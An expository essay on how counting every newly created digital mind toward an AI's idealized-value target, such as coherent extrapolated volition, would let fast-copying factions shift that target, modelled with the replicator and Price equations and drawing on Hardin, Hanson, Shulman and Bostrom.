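# Selection for copying when every created mind counts toward an AI's target values

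## Idealized-value targets and minds that can be copied

An idealized-value target is a goal for a very powerful AI that combines what the members of a population would want if they were better informed and more reflective. Suppose engineers build an AI with such a target and give an equal say to each of the eight billion people now alive and to any mind that comes into existence later. A few thousand people with an unusual view of how the world should be run then buy a data center and fill it with software copies of one member's mind. Once those copies outnumber everyone else, the combined wishes lean toward the group's view, although nobody has changed their mind. Drift in the target is a shift like this one, which comes only from a change in who counts.

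The nearest published case concerns elections. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine humans who can make unlimited exact copies of themselves, and they expect constitutions to change so that elections are not won by whoever can afford the most "voting-clones". Applying this worry to an AI's goal also requires an account of how the AI combines wishes, and some reason to think that copies would still side with their original after a great deal of reflection.

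### What the AI would serve

The best-known idealized-value target is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the initial goal for a superintelligent AI. A person's "volition" is roughly what they would choose if they made no mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B, so an AI that gives him box A has not helped him.

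To find someone's volition, the AI has to model a better-placed version of that person. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives three core directions. The first is more knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade because the friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. The second is considering more arguments, as when a person bent on revenge against a rival family drops the plan after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is better self-knowledge and some added self-control. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes might stop on seeing how much of the campaign came from bitterness toward the people who wear them. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to model how people would influence one another as they matured, since nobody forms their values in isolation.

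Idealized people would still disagree about many things, and a CEV-based AI acts only where their wishes cohere. Arbital suggests that nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but that they would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips, but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

In Yudkowsky's sketch, coherence rises as more people actively agree and as they hold their wishes more strongly, and it falls as more people actively disagree. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one among 60%. Blocking an outcome also takes less agreement than steering toward a specific one. The number of people who hold a wish is therefore only one of several factors, but its influence is enough for the copying problem to arise.

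The extrapolation base is the set of minds whose values the AI idealizes and combines. Whom to include is a design choice, and Arbital considers several candidates: living humans, the dead, other mammals, every sapient being anywhere, and the AI project's own contributors. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive at the time, partly out of fairness and partly to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the AI. Their combined volition would then decide whether to admit anyone else in a later round. He does not think the programmers deserve a larger vote than other people.

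CEV as Yudkowsky wrote it starts from a fixed base, which includes only the minds that exist at a set date. The engineers in the opening case chose open membership, under which every new mind joins the base with an equal say. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would entitle digital minds to political control once they made up an enormous majority. Someone who accepts this for a legislature may find it hard to reject open membership for an AI's goal.

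### Digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. Engineers could conceivably create one by emulation, or uploading, which means scanning the structure of a particular human brain and running a working model of it on a computer. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares this to porting a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works.

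In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require an emulation to implement the same internal causal processes as the original brain, at some chosen level of detail, and not just to behave similarly. They contrast this with a language model trained on a person's diary, which could reproduce the writer's style and opinions but would most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. The distinction matters for whether a copy inherits the original's values, because idealization puts a mind in situations that the original never met, with new facts and new arguments. A copy that only imitates the original's stated opinions could reach different conclusions in those situations than the original would.

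Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and report that no method has recorded the individual signals of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Mapping has advanced faster than recording. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026), and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these demonstrations worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

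Digital minds could also be created without starting from brains. Shulman and Bostrom think machine learning may produce software with its own experiences and desires in the foreseeable future, and allow that it might already have done so to a very limited extent. The copying problem is much the same for both kinds of mind, because both are software.

Human populations grow slowly because, as Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution*, a couple can have only about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. An upload could reproduce almost instantly, and a copy of an adult would already be mature. Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of an upload population at "days or less". At one doubling a day, a single mind would pass eight billion copies in 33 days if enough hardware existed, which is far from certain. Hanson expects uploads to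 multiply only as fast as factories can build their brains and bodies and someone can pay for them. Even then, the limits on growth would be money and law rather than biology.

A copy also has the original's skills and opinions from its first day, so a copied contract lawyer can already practice law and a copied partisan already holds the partisan's views. Hanson expects copying to transmit values far more reliably than upbringing does.

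*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) notes that copies begin with the motives and loyalties of the saved original and may then change as their experiences differ. Hanson adds that a member of a million-copy family might try especially hard to be different from the rest, including in its values. A faction (here, a group of minds with shared values that can create further minds holding those values) that feared such changes could delete its copies after a short period of work and start fresh ones from the saved state. Shulman thinks some groups of emulations would accept this willingly. The values then stay fixed for as long as the faction can keep doing this.

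Shulman and Bostrom raise in a footnote the unsettled question of whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same person. If each person gets one vote, the copies in the data center from the opening case have billions of votes on the first view and share a single vote on the second, at least until they diverge.

### Three senses of "favoring copying"

People sometimes say that a world of digital minds would select for values that favor copying. This can mean several things, which lead to different target values for an AI.

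A person with replicator values wants more copies or descendants of themselves as an end in itself. Few humans have such values. Bostrom remarks that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and that most men have no such wish. He expects at least a few uploads to be exceptions who would copy themselves heavily and give up leisure to do more of it.

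Instrumental copying means making copies to gain influence for some other end. The group with the data center might care only about preserving wilderness and regard the copies as an unwelcome expense. Shulman describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A superorganism could staff an entire army or civil service with copies of one saved mind. Almost any aim could unite such a group, so an observer can infer very little about what a group wants from the fact that it copies itself.

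Other traits lead someone else to copy a mind. Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who is neutral about being copied. A lender offers to pay for a copy, which will repay the loan from its wages, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. If even a few uploads reason this way, copies multiply until contract lawyers' wages fall close to the lowest that any one of those uploads will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers may then be copies of that one person. Lenders speed the process by seeking out capable people with extreme and pliable values. Willingness to work for low wages, diligence and contentment with a hard life spread through the population, even though the lawyer whose copies fill the profession never wanted to multiply or to advance a cause.

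Each of these populations would give the AI different target values. Minds with replicator values might ask for still more copies, though it is an open question whether that wish would survive reflection. The wilderness group would ask for wilderness. The lawyers would ask for whatever hardworking people with modest desires want after reflection, which could be quite ordinary.

### What a market rewards and what a count rewards

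Most published work on selection among uploads concerns a labor market, which selects for what employers pay for. An open count includes copies whether or not they earn anything. Suppose two factions each have enough money to run a thousand copies for a year. One makes contract lawyers, who earn enough to keep at least as many copies running the next year. The other makes minds that do nothing useful, and they stop running when the money runs out. The market favors the lawyers, but if the AI takes its count during that first year, both factions get the same weight.

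The idle faction could get more votes by running its minds slowly. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed takes close to double the hardware, up to speeds well above human speed. If halving the speed likewise takes close to half the hardware, the budget for one mind at ordinary speed pays for nearly two at half speed (somewhat fewer in practice, since a slow mind needs as much memory as a fast one). An employer would get about the same amount of work from the slower minds, but a faction would get nearly twice as many votes.

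Hanson expects uploads who "go wild in copying", simply because they like having copies, to become more numerous in the short term but lose out later in both wealth and population. He expects the long-run winners to be lineages that invest well and buy copies with the returns. An AI that computed its target once, while the wild copiers were ahead, would give them weight based on a population share that, on his forecast, they would later lose. Shulman argues that a superorganism with valuable skills would limit its own numbers, because flooding the market with its labor would drive wages down to subsistence. If every created mind counted toward the AI's target, that restraint would reduce the superorganism's influence on it.

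Predictions from upload economics about which minds will flourish therefore do not carry over directly to an AI's target. They are still relevant, because a faction that wants to hold its share through many recounts has to keep paying for hardware. If it pays out of its copies' wages, it needs copies that employers will hire.

### The argument in three premises

Put generally, drift toward the fastest copiers needs three things to be true:

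1. Factions differ in how fast they make new minds.
2. New minds inherit their makers' values, and keep them when the AI idealizes those values.
3. Greater numbers give a set of values more weight in the combined target.

The first premise comes from Hanson's and Bostrom's work on uploads. The part of the second premise about inheritance comes from Hanson and Shulman. They write about the values that minds actually have, and the claim that those values survive idealization is an added inference. The third premise combines Yudkowsky's account of coherence, in which wider agreement counts for more, with a rule of open membership that he did not propose.

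The main positions differ over which premise fails. The first premise needs differences between factions, which may shrink if copying serves every cause equally well, because every faction then has the same reason to copy. Reflection might remove the wish to multiply, in which case the second premise would fail for replicator values but still hold for the wilderness group. The third premise fails under a rule that closes the base at a set date or makes copies share one vote with their original. One can also accept all three premises and deny that anything has gone wrong, arguing that the new minds have as good a claim to be heard as the old ones.

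## How faster copying becomes a larger share of the target

A small model joins the three premises and gives the speed of the drift as well as its direction. Suppose a population of minds consists of several factions, each growing at its own constant rate. Every mind carries one unit of weight, and copies hold exactly the values of their makers. The AI's target is the plain average of what the members want after idealization. (Other ways of combining wishes respond to numbers differently.)

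### From growth rates to shares

Let nᵢ be the number of minds in faction i. Let rᵢ be its growth rate, meaning the minds it adds minus those that stop running, per existing mind per unit of time. Then dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ, which is exponential growth. Let N be the total number of minds and pᵢ = nᵢ/N the faction's share of them. Because all minds weigh the same, pᵢ is also the faction's weight in the target.

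The share changes for two reasons: the faction grows, and so does the total that divides it. The quotient rule gives

dpᵢ/dt = (dnᵢ/dt)/N − (nᵢ/N) · (dN/dt)/N

The first term equals rᵢpᵢ. In the second, (dN/dt)/N is the growth rate of the whole population, which is the average of the factions' rates weighted by their shares. With R for that average (R = Σ pⱼrⱼ, summed over all factions j), the result is

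dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Biologists call this the replicator equation. In *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026) derive it from population sizes in much the same way, and intend it for any system with heredity, variation and selection. *Cancer treatment scheduling and dynamic heterogeneity in social dilemmas of tumour acidity* (2016) applies the same derivation to competing types of tumor cell.

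A faction gains weight when it grows faster than the average and loses weight when it grows more slowly, even if its own numbers are rising. Growth that all factions share has no effect. The drift depends only on how far one faction's growth rate exceeds another's, so forecasts of the total provide little information about it. For example, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 on digital minds with subjective experience. The experts gave a 65% chance that such minds will exist by 2100 and a 20% chance that they will by 2030, and many expected the minds' collective capacity for welfare to grow rapidly afterwards.

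Solving the equation gives each faction's share at time t:

pᵢ(t) = pᵢ(0)e^(rᵢt) / Σ pⱼ(0)e^(rⱼt)

For any two factions i and j, the denominator cancels when one share is divided by the other, and taking logarithms leaves

ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) at time t = ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) at the start + (rᵢ − rⱼ)t

The left side is the log-odds between the two factions, which changes linearly over time, with a slope equal to the difference in their growth rates. However small that difference, the faster faction eventually overtakes the slower one. Bratus and colleagues show that the shares of all types except the fastest fall to zero in the long run.

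### Two timings

Suppose a faction starts as one mind in a million, or 8,000 among eight billion people, and doubles every month relative to everyone else. Its ratio to everyone else starts at 1 to 999,999. Twenty doublings multiply that ratio by 1,048,576, so the faction passes half of the total weight after about 20 months. An observer would see very little for most of that time, because the faction has only a tenth of one percent after ten months and about 3% after 15. Over the next ten months, it grows from 3% to 97%.

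The second faction starts much larger, at one in a thousand, but its growth rate is only 5 percentage points a year higher than everyone else's. It has 1.2% of the weight after 50 years, about 13% after a century, and half after ln(999)/0.05, or about 138, years. A society could notice and debate this for several generations before the target changed much.

A faction's starting share matters far less than its growth advantage, because the time it takes to reach half the population depends only on the logarithm of that share. Suppose a new faction begins as a single mind in a population of a trillion. If it doubles monthly relative to the rest, it reaches half in 40 months, only twice as long as the faction that began at one in a million. Doubling the growth advantage would halve either time.

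Real growth rates would vary over time, so the accumulated difference between them would replace (rᵢ − rⱼ)t in the formula. A burst of copying then has a lasting effect unless slower growth later reverses it. For Hanson's wild copiers, who multiply early and then lose out, the difference in growth rates would be positive at first and negative afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) worry about the early phase in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They expect unregulated evolution to override the values of existing electorates in favor of whatever is most reproductively fit "in the very short run".

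### From shares to values

So far the model tracks how much weight each faction has. The Price equation, due to George Price, tracks how the average value changes. Let zᵢ measure something that the members of faction i want, such as the percentage of the world's land they would leave wild. Let Z be the average of z over all minds, which in this model is the AI's target. Let wᵢ be the number of minds at a later date that descend from each mind in faction i at an earlier date, counting the original if it is still running, and let W be the average of w. Let Δzᵢ be the average z of those descendants minus zᵢ at the earlier date.

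Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, obtains the equation by splitting the total change in two. One part comes from changes in shares, with each faction's values held as they were. The other comes from changes in values along each line of descent. In statistical notation,

W · ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

ΔZ is the change in the average value, and E is an average over the starting population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when minds that want more wilderness tend to leave more descendants. The change in the average value, multiplied by average reproduction, equals this covariance plus the average change in the value from a mind to its descendants, weighted by the number of descendants.

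Suppose 90% of minds want 10% of the land left wild and a faction of 10% wants 90% left wild. The target is then 18%. The faction triples while the number of other minds stays the same, so W is 1.2 and the faction's share rises to 25%. The covariance is 14.4. Dividing it by 1.2 gives a rise of 12 points, so the target becomes 30%.

Suppose inheritance is imperfect, and the faction's minds at the later date want, on average, only 70% of the land left wild. The transmission term is then −6, which reduces the rise by 5 points, and the target ends at 25%. The two terms would cancel only if the faction's average fell to 42%.

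Some biologists call the Price equation a tautology that only looks like a model. Frank agrees that it is a tautology in the sense that it is an exact identity. He adds that in its abstract form it lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds of selection. The equation therefore cannot predict which faction will copy fastest, but it does show that selection favors any value correlated with fast growth, whether or not that value concerns copying.

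### What exact copying leaves for selection

If every copy is exact and no mind changes its values afterwards, Δz is zero for every faction, so the second term disappears and all of the change in the target comes from the covariance. In biology, transmission often works against selection, as when harmful mutations accumulate. Software could avoid most of this. Bostrom suggests that uploads could check repeatedly that a copy is identical to the original before running it, and that error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible.

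Preventing random mutation would not stop selection among the variants that already exist. Bostrom expects a few uploads to copy themselves heavily, and he points out that these would proliferate even if no new mutants appeared. In the model, a faction that starts with no minds stays at zero, and the fastest-copying faction that starts with at least one eventually takes over.

Selection of this kind also reduces the variation it depends on. Bratus and colleagues show that the population's average growth rate R rises at a speed equal to the variance of its members' growth rates. Once nearly everyone belongs to the fastest faction, the variance is close to zero and the factions' shares stop changing until someone introduces a faster variant. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen without any copying error, including recombining mental modules from different uploads, adding new capacities,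 and ordinary growth and learning. Factions would also have a reason to design such variants deliberately. Exact copying therefore makes the drift more predictable between new designs but does not end it permanently.

### Limits on resources

Exponential population growth cannot continue forever. Bostrom notes that even if a civilization expanded at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as about the square of time, so an exponentially growing population would soon outgrow them. One might hope the drift would stop when the hardware ran out.

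In the simplest case, crowding does not change how fast the shares move. Suppose it lowers every faction's growth rate by the same amount, which depends only on the total number of minds. The average growth rate R falls by that amount too, so rᵢ − R, which determines how fast each share changes, stays the same. *On the asymptotic behavior of the solutions to the replicator equation* (Karev, Novozhilov and Berezovskaya, 2009) notes that growth laws differing only by such a shared term lead to the same replicator equation.

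Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It can lose its resources and die out, or it can survive in undiminished numbers as a shrinking fraction of the whole. While the population is growing, the second is enough for a slower faction to lose its weight in an average. Once the total is fixed, a faction can lose share only by losing minds, which usually requires its hardware to pass to someone else.

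Crowding may also affect factions unequally. Karev and colleagues describe a model in which each type grows at rate bᵢf(N) − dᵢg(N), where bᵢ and dᵢ are the type's own birth and death rates, N is the population size, and f and g describe how crowding changes births and deaths. If crowding lowers f and raises g, the type with the highest ratio of b to d can persist at a population size where all the others shrink. A faction that copies fast but loses many minds might lead while hardware is plentiful and then fall behind one whose minds are easier to keep running.

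Suppose, finally, that property rights are secure and no faction can acquire another's machines. Growth stops once each faction has filled its own machines, but a faction can still gain weight in the target by fitting more minds onto the machines it has.

### The cheapest mind that qualifies

Under these conditions, a faction with a running budget B and a cost c per mind has B/c votes. If two factions have equal budgets and one finds a design that costs a tenth as much to run, it gets ten times as many votes as its rival and holds 91% of their combined weight, even without a head start. A faction can cut its cost per mind by running minds slowly or by making them smaller or simpler.

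Shulman and Bostrom consider a related question about welfare. They imagine a range of minds, from insect-like or even thermostat-like systems to vast superintelligences, with larger minds costing more to build. If welfare rises more slowly than cost, enormous numbers of minimally qualifying minds produce the most total welfare. If it rises faster, a few giant minds produce more. They doubt that human size would be the best size, since that would be a suspicious coincidence.

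In a vote, a mind below the threshold for membership counts for nothing, and a mind just above it counts as much as one a million times larger. Using more resources on a mind than the threshold requires adds no weight, so a faction that cares only about its weight will build minds as close to the threshold as it can.

The test for membership determines how little computation such minds could need. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people are just as aware as anyone else, so a designer might leave such parts out. They add that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to allow extremely minimal implementations. A test based on one of those theories could admit very simple programs. Bostrom and Shulman think the theories may be wrong on this point, and hold that a significant degree of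 consciousness needs significant computation. If they are right, a test that required a significant degree of consciousness would set some minimum on the computation each mind needs.

Even a fairly demanding test would leave biological humans at a disadvantage. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to become much cheaper than a human brain and body, and digital minds don't need housing or protection from disease. In one of their illustrations, the energy that supports a human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year. If every mind counted equally, digital minds would then have 120 times as many votes per unit of energy as humans.

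This pressure acts on values as well as engineering. Some factions would refuse to make stripped-down minds, perhaps because they think a new mind should have a rich life or because they want their descendants to resemble them. They would pay more per vote, so their weight would fall relative to factions without this scruple. In the Price equation, the scruple covaries negatively with reproduction. An open count with a low threshold would select against it even if all factions had equal budgets and secure property.

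### One count or many

How much of this reaches the target depends on when the AI counts. Suppose it counts only once, at time T, and let s be the largest difference in growth rates between any two factions. Then no faction's odds against the rest can rise by more than a factor of e^(sT) before the count. If T is short compared with the time a faction needs to catch up, the drift is small. The faction that begins at one in a million and doubles monthly has 0.4% of the weight if the AI counts after one year and 94% if it counts after two.

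The bound depends on s and T together, so an early date does not protect the target if copying is fast enough. At one relative doubling a day, which is within the range Bostrom considers possible for uploads, the same faction reaches half in 20 days. Announcing the date in advance also gives factions a reason to time their copying for it.

A recurring count, in which the AI keeps recomputing its target as the base changes, has no such bound. The log-odds keep rising linearly, and the target approaches the values of the fastest-growing faction. If the recounts end at a set date, the bound for a single count at that date applies, provided the earlier results have not affected anyone's growth.

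The AI's counts might well affect how fast each group copies itself, because the AI acts on each result before it makes the next count. It could direct hardware toward the groups that currently have the most weight, or restrain copying that the current majority dislikes. Bratus and colleagues analyze a case with this structure, which they call autocatalytic replication. Each type's growth rate is a constant kᵢ multiplied by its current share, so a type grows faster as it becomes more common. The type with the largest product of k and starting share takes over, even if another type has a larger k. A faction that starts with one mind in a thousand would need a constant more than 999 times the majority's to take over, whereas in the basic model any copying advantage would eventually be enough.

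A recurring count could therefore entrench the first majority instead of letting the fastest copiers dominate the target. The outcome depends on how strongly the AI's actions favor those who already have weight. If the AI served everyone's wishes without affecting how fast they copied, the basic model would still apply.

### Where the model fails

If all factions grow at the same rate, rᵢ equals R for each of them and their shares stay constant. The average can also stay constant when growth rates differ, as long as the rates are unrelated to values. For example, fast copiers who want more wilderness might balance equally fast copiers who want less. The average therefore shifts only if growth rates are correlated with values, so the simple form of the first premise, that factions differ in how fast they make new minds, is not quite enough.

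Imperfect inheritance can slow the drift or stop it. If a faction has a growth advantage s over everyone else, and its members adopt the majority's values and slower growth at a rate m, its share p changes at the rate sp(1 − p) − mp. If m is smaller than s, the share settles at 1 − m/s instead of rising to 100%. The faction with the 5-point yearly advantage would level off at 60% if 2% of its members defected each year, and would never spread if 5% did. The faction that doubles monthly would have to lose about half its members every month to stop it from spreading. Changes of mind at an ordinary human pace could stop the slow drift but would hardly affect the fast one, especially if a faction can replace its wavering copies from a saved state.

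Bratus and colleagues describe a more drastic version of this failure in biological models where replicators are long sequences and each position can mutate. Above a critical error rate, called the error threshold, the population keeps almost no trace of its fittest type. The sequences end up spread nearly evenly over all the possibilities, and selection has practically no effect. Exact copying of software would stay far below such a threshold, but idealization might not if small differences between copies led them to very different conclusions after long reflection.

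The model also fails if copies do not add weight, as when they share one vote with their original. The faction of 8,000 people would then keep the weight of 8,000 people however many copies it ran, so the replicator equation would describe changes in the population but not in the target.

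## The view that open membership hands the target to the fastest copiers

Several writers give reasons to expect that digital minds would come close to meeting the conditions of the simple model unless someone intervened. None of them discusses an AI that sets its goal by counting minds, but together their arguments make a good case that open membership would let the fastest copiers decide what the AI serves. The oldest of these arguments concerns human families.

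### A freedom to breed and an equal claim

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagines a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, so his gain is nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the harm from the extra grazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture.

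Hardin applies the same reasoning to population. If every family lived only on its own resources, parents who had more children than they could feed would leave fewer descendants, and nobody else would need to care how many they had. A welfare state removes this check. Hardin asks how such a state should deal with a family, religion, race or class that adopts "overbreeding as a policy to secure its own aggrandizement". He concludes that a society cannot safely combine the freedom to breed with a belief that everyone born has an equal right to the commons.

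Open membership creates the same combination, with influence over the AI as the commons. In the simple model, a faction with a share p of N minds raises its share by (1 − p)/(N + 1) when it makes one more mind. If the faction has 1% of the minds, 99% of the new mind's weight therefore comes from other people. Suppose two factions start with half the weight each. If both multiply their numbers by a thousand, they still have half each, and both have paid for the hardware. If only one does, the other is left with about 0.1%.

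The problem is harder to notice here than in the pasture. Bostrom points out that a government that guaranteed uploads a minimum income and let them reproduce without limit would quickly go bankrupt, which would force it to change the policy. An AI needs almost no resources to give a new mind an equal say, so no similar crisis would force anyone to reconsider open membership.

Hardin's argument against appeals to conscience also applies to asking people not to copy themselves. Hardin argues that such appeals cannot limit breeding in the long run, because the people who ignore them have more children. If children tend to share their parents' attitude, whether through genes or upbringing, the share of people who would heed the appeal gradually shrinks. This could happen quickly among digital minds. Suppose 99% of minds agree to stop copying and the other 1% double in number every year. After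 seven years the second group has 56% of the weight. The argument depends on attitudes being inherited, which is uncertain for human children but much more reliable for copies.

Hardin thinks people have to give up the freedom to breed. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, objects that Hardin considered only solutions imposed by a state, which either manages the commons or enforces private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented other solutions. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered locations, drew lots for them and moved one location along each day. They monitored and enforced the scheme themselves. However, they had also agreed to limit the number of fishing licenses, and open membership rules out that kind of limit.

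### Why copies might differ from children

Arguments of this type have been poor forecasts for humans. Bostrom (2009) notes that Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would keep workers poor, would have been surprised by how far fertility has fallen in rich countries. When Bostrom wrote, world population was growing by just over 1% a year, and the world economy had grown by an average of about 3% a year over three decades. Anyone who expects the fastest copiers to take over needs to explain why this has not happened with human reproduction.

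Bostrom and Hanson both answer that human preferences have not yet adapted to modern conditions. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. Most people want sex and children, but few want reproductive success as such, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society froze in their present state, he would expect this to change. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture might change sooner, by spreading ideas that favor large families.

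Hanson likewise treats the falling populations of Europe as a temporary result of rapid change. Income per person has been rising for only a few centuries, or about a dozen generations, which is too short for selection to reshape what people want. Copying removes this delay, since uploads can go through many "generations" while the world changes very little. Darwinian evolution would then powerfully influence human values again.

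People pick up many values from friends, books and teachers, which might swamp any they inherit. Hanson replies that people also differ in how readily they accept values from outside the family, and that selection can act on this readiness too if it can be inherited. He adds that outside ideas would interfere less among uploads, because copying passes on the original's values so reliably.

Besides the contentment with a hard life already mentioned, Hanson expects uploads to give up luxuries that do not add to their long-term productivity. He also expects their attitude to death to change. An upload might make a copy for a risky venture that will probably fail, after which the copy would run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse to create such a copy. Others would regard its end as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, since the original would lose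 only what the copy experienced after it was made. Hanson expects the second attitude to spread.

He also expects selection to work against the desire for children, although he thinks this may be the hardest human value to change. A child is expensive to raise, while a copy of a trained adult can start work at once. A population that had multiplied enormously might therefore have little interest in parenthood. If these minds dominated an AI's target, and if their attitudes survived reflection, the AI would have different values about death, leisure and family life, whether or not it valued copying.

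Hanson expects total wealth to rise, and argues that almost everyone could be better off if people spread their investments widely enough. He says those who do not want to be copied heavily should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

His scenario assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely because AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. But the argument does not depend on that order. The philosophers Mogensen, Saad and Butlin consider conscious AI systems that are not copies of anyone. They think the population of such systems could explode very rapidly if developers have incentives to build them and nothing discourages them, because software is so easy to copy at scale. The values that multiplied would then be those of whichever systems people chose to run in large numbers.

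### Losing out without losing anything

Bostrom is more worried than Hanson about where such selection might lead. He describes two scenarios. In the first, uploads buy mental functions from specialists: one module for arithmetic, another for putting thoughts into words, and eventually one for decisions about their personal lives. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The process could end in a society with enormous wealth and technical ability in which nothing is conscious. In the second, the workers are still conscious, but they do only dull, intense work, because time spent on love, jokes or music lowers their output.

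If an open count admits only conscious minds to the extrapolation base, the systems in the first scenario might own nearly everything and still have no say in the AI's target. The workers in the second scenario would all qualify, so in this respect the second scenario, though less extreme, is the greater threat to the target.

Bostrom considers the hope that play and art would survive as signals, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to support it. He gives three reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Auditors might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities with fewer resources. And some costly displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies at which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of property.

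Bostrom calls minds that keep consciousness and leisure interests "eudaemonic agents". Such minds could die off or become a smaller and smaller fraction of the population. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because their competitors would use up resources that could have gone to better purposes. But if the law still protects property, the minority can at least live as it likes on what it owns, as Hanson's rich but marginalized lineages would.

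An AI that governs the world according to an average could remove that protection. Suppose 1% of minds own half the land. A market would let them control that land, but the AI would give them only 1% of the say in what anyone may do with it. Unless the target includes some respect for property or minorities, a shrinking share of the population could be as bad for them as dying out. Bostrom does not make this argument, but it follows from his distinction once influence depends on numbers.

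Bostrom does not predict any of this. He aims to undermine confidence in what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has done so in the past. He says there is no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that the default course is bad, and recommends agnosticism. His discussion of remedies applies only if that assumption is true.

### Why removing the fast copiers would fail

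Bostrom sees only two remedies. Society could prevent minds with damaging, fitness-maximizing preferences from arising, or it could change the conditions so that eudaemonic minds thrive instead.

Prevention would have to cover learning and the other sources of new variants listed earlier, as well as copying errors. Bostrom thinks this might require a completely static society with no experiments or social change, which he considers undesirable in itself. Even that would not be enough, because he expects that some people alive today already have such preferences. They "would somehow have to disappear from the population", and he sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about.

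The same difficulty applies to an open count. Any base that includes all living humans includes these people. They would remain a small minority with correspondingly small influence if the base were fixed, but under open membership their small starting number would only delay the result.

The other remedy is to change what Bostrom calls the fitness function, which is how a mind's traits affect how much it reproduces. A government could ban outsourcing of mental functions, but this would sacrifice a lot of useful work. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidize minds of the eudaemonic type. He doubts that people would achieve the same result by spending their own money. A million people might all want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. Restraint in copying has the same problem,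 since one mind's restraint barely affects the AI's target.

A single country could not apply the remedy for long. If it taxed its most efficient minds while its rivals did not, the rivals would grow faster and eventually marginalize it. Selection would then act on states instead of individuals. Bostrom adds that countries that expected to lose might abandon their eudaemonic policies in advance, so the effects of a long evolutionary process would appear almost immediately.

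Anticipation could have an especially strong effect on a count. Suppose a group dislikes copying but learns that an AI will soon set its target by counting minds. It may fill a data center with copies just because it expects its opponents to do so. No mind has yet replaced any other, and nobody's ultimate values have changed, but growth rates have jumped. (If every group responded equally well, the shares would stay the same, which is the main objection to this whole view.)

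### A singleton that counts everyone

Since local action fails, Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a widely shared, self-enforcing moral code. It could leave most people's lives alone and allow a wide variety of minds, including some that were not eudaemonic. With no outside competitors, it could tax efficient but undesirable ways of life without falling behind anyone.

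Bostrom's list of possible singletons also includes a benevolent superintelligent machine with overwhelming power. An AI that could carry out an idealized-value target for the whole world would fit this description. One might therefore hope that building one would solve the evolutionary problem.

Bostrom says, however, that a lack of outside competitors is not enough. A singleton also has to regulate its internal affairs so that no development inside it can overturn its constitution. We can infer from his text that an idealized-value target works as the AI's constitution, because it determines what the AI does with its power. If every new mind has an equal say in that target, a faction can change it by multiplying, without rebelling or breaking any rule, and the AI will then enforce the faction's values on everyone else. Counting every new mind therefore lets selection among factions continue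 after selection among states has stopped.

A serious reply is that the AI could restrain copying if its current target called for that, and the original majority would have most of the weight for a long time. In the earlier example, the faction that starts at one in a million and doubles monthly still has only about 3% after 15 months. A majority that understood the danger could have the AI tax copying, limit it or close the base, and Bostrom's remedy would then work as intended.

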